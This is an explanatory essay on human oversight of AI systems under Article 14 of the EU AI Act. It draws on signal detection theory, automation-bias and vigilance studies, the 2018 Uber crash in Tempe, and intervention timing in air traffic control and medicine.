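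Unexpected performance often appears only across many outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider expects every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's limit. Yet each of the seven choices may look reasonable, and selecting one more woman would remove the discrepancy. The overseer still has to decide whether this numerical evidence of unfairness is enough. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, look for changes in data from many days or weeks.

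People can miss even an obvious fault when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Training in a tool's typical failures teaches controllers where to look, but it may make them less likely to notice a failure that nobody has seen before.

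### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint mark on a radar screen is an aircraft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. Each output is either faulty or sound, and the overseer either rejects or accepts it. Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, accepting a faulty output is a miss, and rejecting a sound output is a false alarm.

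The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from their threshold, which is how suspicious an output must look before they act. A simple accuracy score combines the two. A controller who becomes warier after a near miss will catch more faults and also reject more good headings, without getting better at telling them apart.

In the standard version of the theory, every output arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for sound outputs form a bell curve, and the amounts for faulty outputs form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of such a curve. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

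d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. For the controller who catches 80% of the heading tool's faulty suggestions and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05, which gives a d′ of about 2.9.

The table shows this controller's results over 10,000 suggestions, first with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time and then with one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. In the last column, the controller has raised the threshold until they reject only 0.1% of sound suggestions.

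| | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty | 0.1% faulty, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 80 | 8 | about 4 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 2 | about 6 |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 198 | about 200 | about 10 |
| Share of rejections that are warranted | about 29% | about 4% | about 30% |

With the better tool, the controller is just as skilled as before but now raises about 25 false alarms for every real fault they catch. This is because there are now so many sound suggestions that the 2% the controller wrongly doubts far outnumber the faults. Pilots and managers may lose patience with the controller, and the controller may lose confidence in their own doubts.

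The natural response is to raise the threshold. A false alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average sound suggestion. The average faulty suggestion is only 2.90 above it, so only about 42% of faulty suggestions look suspicious enough to reject. The exact figure depends on the bell curves, which are an idealisation, but any overseer with limited sensitivity must accept more missed faults to get fewer false alarms.

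The higher threshold prevents about 190 needless rejections but lets nearly four more faults through, so it is better only if a missed fault is less than about fifty times as bad as a needless rejection. That might be true in a hiring office. In air traffic control, a needless rejection usually adds a few minutes of flying time, while a missed fault could kill hundreds of people, so the controller should keep the lower threshold even though most rejections will be needless.

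A more reliable system can therefore be harder to oversee, though it isn't necessarily more dangerous. Even with the higher threshold, about six faults get through in 10,000 suggestions, compared with twenty for the worse tool. But the controller now catches four faults instead of eighty. Nearly all of the safety comes from the tool, and an air traffic service would be wrong to count on the controller to stop most of the remaining faults.

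### Long watches and rare faults

The calculation treats the controller as equally alert all day, but people's alertness varies. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, about one a second, and responded whenever it made a double jump, which happened about a dozen times every half hour. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

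Many laboratories have found the same decline with other tasks. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, describes an experiment in which people also responded more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, until an interruption helped them recover. Researchers disagree about the cause. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory used signal detection theory to argue that watchers mainly raise their threshold for reporting a signal. Later experiments with faster and more demanding displays also found a loss of sensitivity.

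Mackworth's participants had many signals to find, but a controller who gets 200 suggestions a shift from an AI tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time will encounter a fault only about once every five shifts. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The 80% hit rate in the example is therefore probably too high for a very reliable AI tool.

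Controllers also have other work to do, which seems to matter a great deal. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested 40 people in a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants, while for others it switched every ten minutes between detecting about 56% and about 88% of malfunctions.

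Participants whose monitor changed in reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor had constant reliability caught about 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch, and they detected failures efficiently whether or not the monitor's reliability changed. Complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it usually works, therefore seems to depend on having other tasks that compete for attention as well as on trust.

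Experienced air traffic controllers also miss problems when automation fails. In a realistic simulation by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), controllers had a device that pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, far fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had been detecting conflicts without the device. An air traffic service could try to keep controllers alert without making the tool less reliable, either by changing which task the tool does from hour to hour or by planting test faults among its outputs so that controllers see more faults.

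### Professionals checking AI output

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. Studies in aviation disagree about which is more common. Two found more errors of commission, while another found omissions in 55% of cases and no errors of commission. Recent experiments in medical imaging have mostly studied commission, since it is easy to give a doctor a wrong suggestion and see what happens.

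*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings on breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

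The researchers made up the suggestions, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be unlikely to stay in use for long. But the error rate makes the result more worrying in one respect, because readers had twelve chances to notice that something was wrong, and fewer errors would have given them less reason for suspicion.

A smaller experiment had a different result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed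 at 63.3%.

Each of these percentages comes from only 30 ratings, so the experts may have been unaffected by chance or because of the task. The AI marked a particular spot, which an expert could examine and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS category is an overall judgement that doesn't show the reader where to look. In both experiments, experience gave at least some protection. In an older study, pilots with about 440 hours of flying also detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency.

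A rise in average accuracy can hide people's failure to notice an AI's mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students and professionals interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas it had relied on. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong but still gained 4.4 points overall. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that an AI assistant similarly improved pathologists' overall results but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

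Sometimes the overseer affects how well the system works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators examined the same five patients with live ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the angle and pressure of the probe change the image the system receives. The operators correctly recommended whether to take a tissue sample 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% of the time afterwards. Five patients is a very small sample, but experiments that give everyone the same good images clearly leave out a source of error. An air traffic controller who enters the wrong flight level into the heading tool creates a similar fault and would have difficulty noticing it.

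### Whether awareness reduces automation bias

Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the evidence that awareness changes what people do is weak. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never do this on such an alert and would only reduce the engine to idle. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, experts included, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

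Training against automation bias has had mixed results. Some training reduced errors of commission but not omission, while a programme for student pilots did reduce errors of omission. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the benefits of training overseers and of showing them confidence scores inconsistent. Accountability was more successful in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), where people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

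Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They point out that it places the duty on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. A software company can't do much about a controller who is tired at the end of a night shift. They therefore argue that the deployer's duty to assign competent and trained people should include making them aware of automation bias, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

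They also argue that a paragraph in the manual isn't enough to meet the duty, though they expect some providers to treat it as a matter of notification. Their reason is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings work can't know that they do. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, similarly counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

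Enforcing the duty would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and accepting one bad heading doesn't prove that a controller had automation bias, since the controller might have checked it carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. An authority would need to examine many decisions and know which ones were correct. People may not even agree on that for questions such as fairness in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical form of proof for now. For example, an expert could see from time stamps in the logs that a controller had been accepting every heading within a second.

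A warning can also make controllers too suspicious. If it doesn't help them tell good headings from bad ones, it only lowers their threshold for rejecting a suggestion. The controller in the earlier example could catch 90% of faults this way, up from 80%, but would then reject about 5.3% of sound suggestions. With the more reliable tool, the controller would catch one more fault per 10,000 suggestions but needlessly reject more than 300 additional sound ones. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that Article 14 encourages providers to err in this direction, because it mentions over-reliance on AI but not the opposite tendency to distrust it. The additional caution might be worth it in air traffic control, but needless rejections in medicine or hiring can harm patients and applicants.

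Their most useful objection is that the law targets awareness of automation bias when it could target the bias itself. For example, giving an overseer fewer cases per hour may reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be better, but they doubt that legislators will require this for every high-risk system, because of the cost. A checklist would have to indicate where the evidence for a remedy conflicts, as it does for training.

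### Automatic monitors and alarms

Software can do some of the searching if people struggle to find rare faults. One kind of monitor compares each new situation with those in the system's training and test data, for instance by traffic density, aircraft speed and wind, and flags any that differ too much. Another method is to train several versions of a system separately and flag cases where they disagree. The system can then warn the overseer or decline to answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends declining when an input is outside what the system supports.

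However, monitoring for unfamiliar inputs is not a reliable way to find wrong outputs. The tool may handle an unusual traffic pattern well, and a wrong wind reading within the normal range won't look unfamiliar. An input monitor works better alongside one that checks outputs by independent means. For the heading tool, a simple program could use a separate source of wind data to project the suggested flight path and calculate whether the aircraft stays far enough from other aircraft.

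Monitors can also look for unfairness. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes one that prompts the user to check an output that may be unfair. The paper suggests that users might learn with experience to predict when the system will produce such outputs, but confirming this would take an experiment with real overseers.

A monitor can help a great deal if it raises the proportion of faults among the cases a person checks. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the heading tool's faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound suggestions. It would flag about 109 of 10,000 suggestions from the more reliable tool, nine of them faulty. A controller who checks only the flagged suggestions, with the same skill as before, catches about seven of the ten faults and rejects two sound suggestions. More than three quarters of the controller's rejections are now correct, compared with 4% when they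 checked everything.

This result assumes that the monitor and the controller make unrelated mistakes. If the same faults are hard for both to detect, the controller will miss more of the flagged ones. People also become complacent about the monitor, as they do about other automation. The controller will tend to stop looking at unflagged suggestions, as participants did in the 1993 experiment, so faults the monitor misses will probably go through.

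False alarms also add up across monitors. At 200 suggestions a shift, this monitor would give about two, which is manageable. Ten monitors with the same false alarm rate, for wind, radar quality, aircraft type and so on, would give about twenty. Gaube and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by priority so that they don't overwhelm overseers. This works only if someone decides which alerts matter least, and the provider may hesitate to do that because leaving out an alert could count against the provider after an accident.

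Research in health care supports the common view that false alarms make people ignore true ones. The evidence from air traffic control is more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Nearly half were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert.

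These controllers could see the traffic for themselves and judge each alert against it. A warning that the heading tool is working with unfamiliar data gives a controller much less to check. Unless the warning shows what is unfamiliar and which suggestions are affected, the controller can only believe it or ignore it, and after enough false warnings most people will probably ignore it.

### Judging before seeing the answer

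Another remedy is to have people decide for themselves before the system shows its answer. A controller who has already chosen a heading can compare it with the system's suggestion, and notices at once when the two differ.

Judging first doesn't remove automation bias, though. The students in the radiography experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and still lost 9.6 points when it was wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their first judgement of a mammogram. When they changed the BI-RADS category, it was sometimes because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves, and sometimes for unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.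 In those cases the AI may have reassured them without prompting them to look at the image again.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's advice at the start with showing it after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In terms of signal detection theory, they seem to have had a lower threshold for rejecting advice, rather than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. People may become attached to an answer once they have committed to it.

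A more dependable benefit is the record of each decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises clinics to store the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A clinic can then count how often the AI led a clinician to change a correct decision to a wrong one, which is impossible if it keeps only the final decision.

This takes time because the person does the whole task and then compares the results. An air traffic service that bought the heading tool to handle more traffic can't have controllers work out every heading themselves. It could ask them to do so for a small share of suggestions, mostly those near storms. If the tool sends headings to the cockpit by itself, controllers can only make this comparison after the shift, using recorded traffic. That could reveal a recurring fault, but too late to help the aircraft in the recording.

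## Taking over or stopping in time

A controller who spots a bad heading still has to respond in time. The actions in points (d) and (e) of Article 14 suit different moments, and an overseer who can do one of them may not be able to do another.

### From disregarding to stopping

The earliest option is not to use the system. A controller who sees a line of storms approaching can start working by hand before the heading tool makes a wrong suggestion. This is the easiest choice to make calmly, but the controller has to know where the tool's operational domain ends, and the employer has to accept slower work.

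An overseer can disregard or override an output that has not yet taken effect. An air traffic controller disregards a suggested heading by not passing it on to the pilot, and overrides it by giving the pilot a different one. Disregarding is often enough in an office, where a recruiter who ignores a low score can read the application instead. But if a controller disregards a heading meant to separate two converging aircraft, they are still converging, so the controller usually needs a better heading as well as a reason to doubt the first one.

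Reversing means undoing an output that has already taken effect. A bank can reverse a loan refusal with a letter. A controller can cancel a heading that the tool has sent to the cockpit, but by then the aircraft has moved and other traffic may block the way back. Nobody can reverse unnecessary surgery. Much of the protection from an overseer on the loop depends on reversal, so this arrangement suits decisions that take effect slowly or are easy to undo.

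Intervening and stopping act on the system itself. A controller might intervene by taking two aircraft away from the tool and leaving it to handle the rest. Stopping the tool ends everything it was doing, including what it was doing well. That is the right response to a fault that could affect every output, such as a wrong wind reading, but excessive for one odd heading. If a provider offers only a stop button, overseers will probably hesitate to press it, because acting on even a small doubt would mean losing all of the tool's help.

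### The exception Parliament wanted

The Commission's 2021 proposal required a stop button or similar procedure but did not specify what should happen after someone used it. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the system should come to a halt in a safe state. Under the same amendment, reproduced on EUR-Lex, the ability to intervene or stop the system would not be required "if the human interference increases the risks" or would worsen performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final text on the European Commission's page keeps the safe state but omits this exception.

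The idea behind the exception was sensible, since some automatic protections exist because people react too slowly or wrongly in an emergency. But the part about performance could have exempted a great many systems. In the storm example, only about one in six of the controller's rejections was justified in ordinary weather, compared with four in five near storms. A provider could have used the results from ordinary weather to argue that human interference made performance worse, and left out the controls that people would need in a storm.

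The part about risk has a different weakness. People usually stop a system because they believe it is making a mistake. Whether their interference increases the risk depends on whether they are right, which may only become clear afterwards.

Without the exception, a strict reading of point (e) would keep a system that has no safe state off the market. A milder reading fits the text better. The overseer must be able to intervene "or" interrupt, and the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could offer ways to intervene where no halt would be safe. No court has confirmed this reading. On either reading, the provider has to justify the solution for its own system and can't rely on a general claim that human intervention makes things worse.

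A safe state often depends more on the surrounding operation than on the software. Suppose controllers can handle 30 aircraft in a block of airspace with the heading tool but only 15 without it, and each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross. If the air traffic service closes the airspace to new arrivals as soon as a controller presses stop, and the aircraft are spread evenly, half of them will leave within six minutes. The tool has to keep running in some restricted form during that time, perhaps handling only aircraft that are already well apart. Neighbouring controllers also need room for the traffic that can no longer enter.

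This gradual stop is impossible if the tool has crashed or its data are corrupt. To prepare for this, the air traffic service needs an independent backup or enough extra controllers, or it has to limit traffic to 15 aircraft from the start, which removes much of the reason for buying the tool. A provider can therefore supply a working stop button that the customer has no safe way to use.

### Ninety seconds

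An intervention only helps if it takes effect before the harm occurs. The overseer has to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and then the aircraft, train or patient has to respond. In symbols:

t(notice) + t(diagnose and decide) + t(act) + t(respond) < t(harm)

Suppose two aircraft are converging and in 90 seconds will be closer together than the required distance. The times below are invented, but each is possible even with a careful controller.

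| Step | Time needed | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The controller notices that the heading is wrong | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| The controller works out the conflict and chooses another heading | 25 seconds | 35 seconds |
| The controller instructs the pilot, who repeats the instruction | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The aircraft turns far enough to keep the required distance | 30 seconds | 10 seconds too late |

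The total is 30 + 25 + 15 + 30 = 100 seconds, so the intervention fails even though everyone carried out every step. If investigators later asked only whether the controller could detect the fault and override the tool, they would find that the controller could do both.

Switching off the tool would not have helped, because the aircraft was already flying the wrong heading. A faster override button would have saved a few seconds at most. Noticing and diagnosing the problem faster would save the most time. An alert that cut the time to notice from 30 seconds to 5 would reduce the total to 75 seconds. If the alert also proposed a checked alternative heading, it could reduce the total further, but the controller would then depend on a second automated suggestion.

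An average of 75 seconds is still not good enough, because some controllers are slower than others and all of them are slower when the radio is busy. If the total time follows a bell curve with a mean of 75 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about 16% of interventions will take longer than 90 seconds. A provider designing for such emergencies should therefore work backwards from the slow cases. If the steps after noticing can take 85 seconds, a warning 90 seconds ahead leaves only 5 seconds to notice it.

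### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human operator whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

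The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour when the system detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time it changed its classification, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

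According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the situation already exceeded what Uber allowed its braking system to handle. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator instead. *Blind Spot* adds that the developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these features behaved erratically. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

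The system alerted the operator about a second after it recognised the emergency, roughly 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody can respond in that time. The operator could therefore act as a safeguard only if she was already watching the road and could recognise the danger without the system's help.

She was looking down towards her phone. Video from inside the car shows that she looked back at the road about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

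The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 miles an hour, the car was about 113 metres from the point of impact when the system detected Herzberg. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to start braking hard on a dry road would have stopped within about 60 metres, and so could have reacted about two and a half seconds later and still stopped in time. Someone supervising an automated car may use up those seconds waiting to see whether it brakes by itself, which an ordinary driver has no reason to do.

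The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had not properly recognised or controlled this risk. The company's risk assessment and supervision of operators were inadequate. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. The unit testing the cars in Tempe had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

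Afterwards Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. Fortune reports that Uber also told investigators its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments for tests of self-driving cars. The regulator would then examine, among other things, how the companies monitor whether operators are paying attention.

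The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the one charged with negligent homicide, in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. For the final alert, it is plainly unreasonable. The 5.6 seconds before impact are harder to judge, because responding was physically possible but required steady attention to a car that usually needed no help.

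### Losing the picture and the skill

Someone who takes over a car from automation may first have to work out what a person already steering would know, such as the car's speed, the traffic behind it and what the driver ahead has just done. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. They call the difficulty of taking over without it the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

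Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task and an expert system that eventually failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. People who had kept more control of the decisions while the system worked lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of this loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. For the controller with the heading tool, this would add time to diagnosis, on top of any delay in noticing the fault.

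*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also tended to reduce situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The heading tool carries this risk because it chooses a heading. A tool that only highlighted converging aircraft would leave the controller to work out and choose the heading.

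Skill loss takes longer and doesn't affect all skills equally. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An overseer needs those same thinking skills to diagnose a fault.

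The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

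The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that the AI caused it, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or more tired, as critics argued soon after publication. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Their skills may have declined, with the AI making up for part of the loss, or the patients or working conditions may have changed.

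"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word because the two periods lasted about three months each, which seems short for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less carefully when there were none. A habit like that might be easier to correct than a lost skill. A stronger study would follow similar doctors with and without access to AI for several years and regularly test both groups without it.

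The time condition depends more on whether doctors or controllers perform worse without the system than on why. If they do, the customer can't assume that they will be as good a fallback as they were on the day of purchase. Regular work without the tool is the obvious countermeasure, but it takes up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

### The same questions in other settings

Air traffic control is unusual because aircraft can't simply stop. Other settings allow more time or have a better safe state, and some give the overseer more practice.

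| Setting | Is there a safe state? | How much time is there? | Does the overseer keep practising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control with the heading tool | Only if controllers can handle the remaining traffic | Often a minute or two | Only with regular work without the tool |
| Automated road vehicles | Usually a stop at the roadside; stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous | Seconds | Less as the car drives more |
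| Automated trains | Usually a stop, except in places such as a burning tunnel | Seconds for an obstacle, minutes for many faults | Little, unless drivers have scheduled manual runs |
| Hospital diagnosis | Usually: a doctor examines the case without AI | Hours or weeks; seconds during a procedure | Yes, if doctors still read the same kinds of case |
| Industrial and nuclear control rooms | Often a shutdown, but cooling or other functions must continue | Minutes to hours, after automatic protection has acted | Mostly in simulators |

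Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in 26 seconds. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. This is safer than Uber's arrangement in Tempe because the car can stop without the driver, although stopping on a motorway still carries some risk.

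Stopping is usually safe for a train because signalling keeps other trains away from it. But a train at 300 kilometres an hour that slows by one metre per second every second needs almost three and a half kilometres to stop, much further than a person can see on most lines. Someone watching the track through a camera therefore can't be the main protection against obstacles. Stopping can also be dangerous when there is a fire in a tunnel, because passengers may be trapped in smoke. On many European trains, the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake and keep going until the train is out of the tunnel. Railway engineers thus allowed for the kind of case that worried Parliament by giving a trained person an override and keeping the passenger's brake.

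Hospital doctors often have time to compare an AI result with other tests, and they can read the scan themselves if they don't trust it. But this time only helps if someone checks the result. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that sorts prostate scans. When the system is confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis, and only the other scans go to a radiologist. The paper cites a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of sorting.

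A missed cancer may take months or years to do serious harm, so a radiologist would have time to override the result, but under this arrangement no radiologist sees the scan. One remedy is for radiologists to reread a random sample of the confident negatives. If ten of 1,000 confident negatives in a year were wrong and the hospital reread 100 of the 1,000, it would find about one of the ten errors on average. That would do little for the other nine patients, but it could prompt the hospital to investigate and send more scans to radiologists.

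In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) analyses 40 interviews about AI in English health care, using a list of risks he had earlier drawn up from 48 public reports on the Tempe crash. One of the risks is "invisible automation", where an organisation lacks good ways of keeping people aware of what a system is doing. Another is a failure cascade, in which linked failures follow one another so quickly that people have few chances to step in. The prostate system seems more exposed to invisible automation, because doctors never see its confident negatives.

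**Control rooms.** A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but this alone doesn't make it safe, because the fuel goes on producing heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards. German design rules require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without relying on operators, which gives people time to find out what is wrong. This is a more dependable way to meet the time condition than asking operators to be faster.

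During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators had time to intervene but used it badly. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the command to close had been sent. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and cut the flow. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on.

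This is probably the best case for Parliament's exception, since human interference with a working safety system made the accident much worse. But after more than two hours, operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve. A rule that took away their power to intervene might have prevented both actions. A control panel that showed the real position of the leaking valve would have helped them avoid the interference and stop the leak sooner.

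The legal rules also differ between these settings. Cars and trains, like aircraft, come under product laws that are to incorporate the AI Act's requirements separately. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules, moved machinery into the same group and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, with those requirements applying by 2 August 2028. AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity are among the listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 will apply to them directly.

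### Medical devices under two laws

Article 14 will also apply directly to most medical AI. This software already has to meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which usually requires an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that manufacturers therefore have to comply with both laws.

The AI Act and device law overlap heavily on documentation and on monitoring performance after sale, but much less on oversight. Shojaei and colleagues found the duties on human oversight almost entirely in the AI Act. Device law covers oversight only in part, through general software requirements. Under these, manufacturers must reduce the risks when a fault occurs, but they don't have to make it possible for a person to override the output. Device law is stricter on incident reporting, since manufacturers must report a significant rise in incidents that are not serious by themselves.

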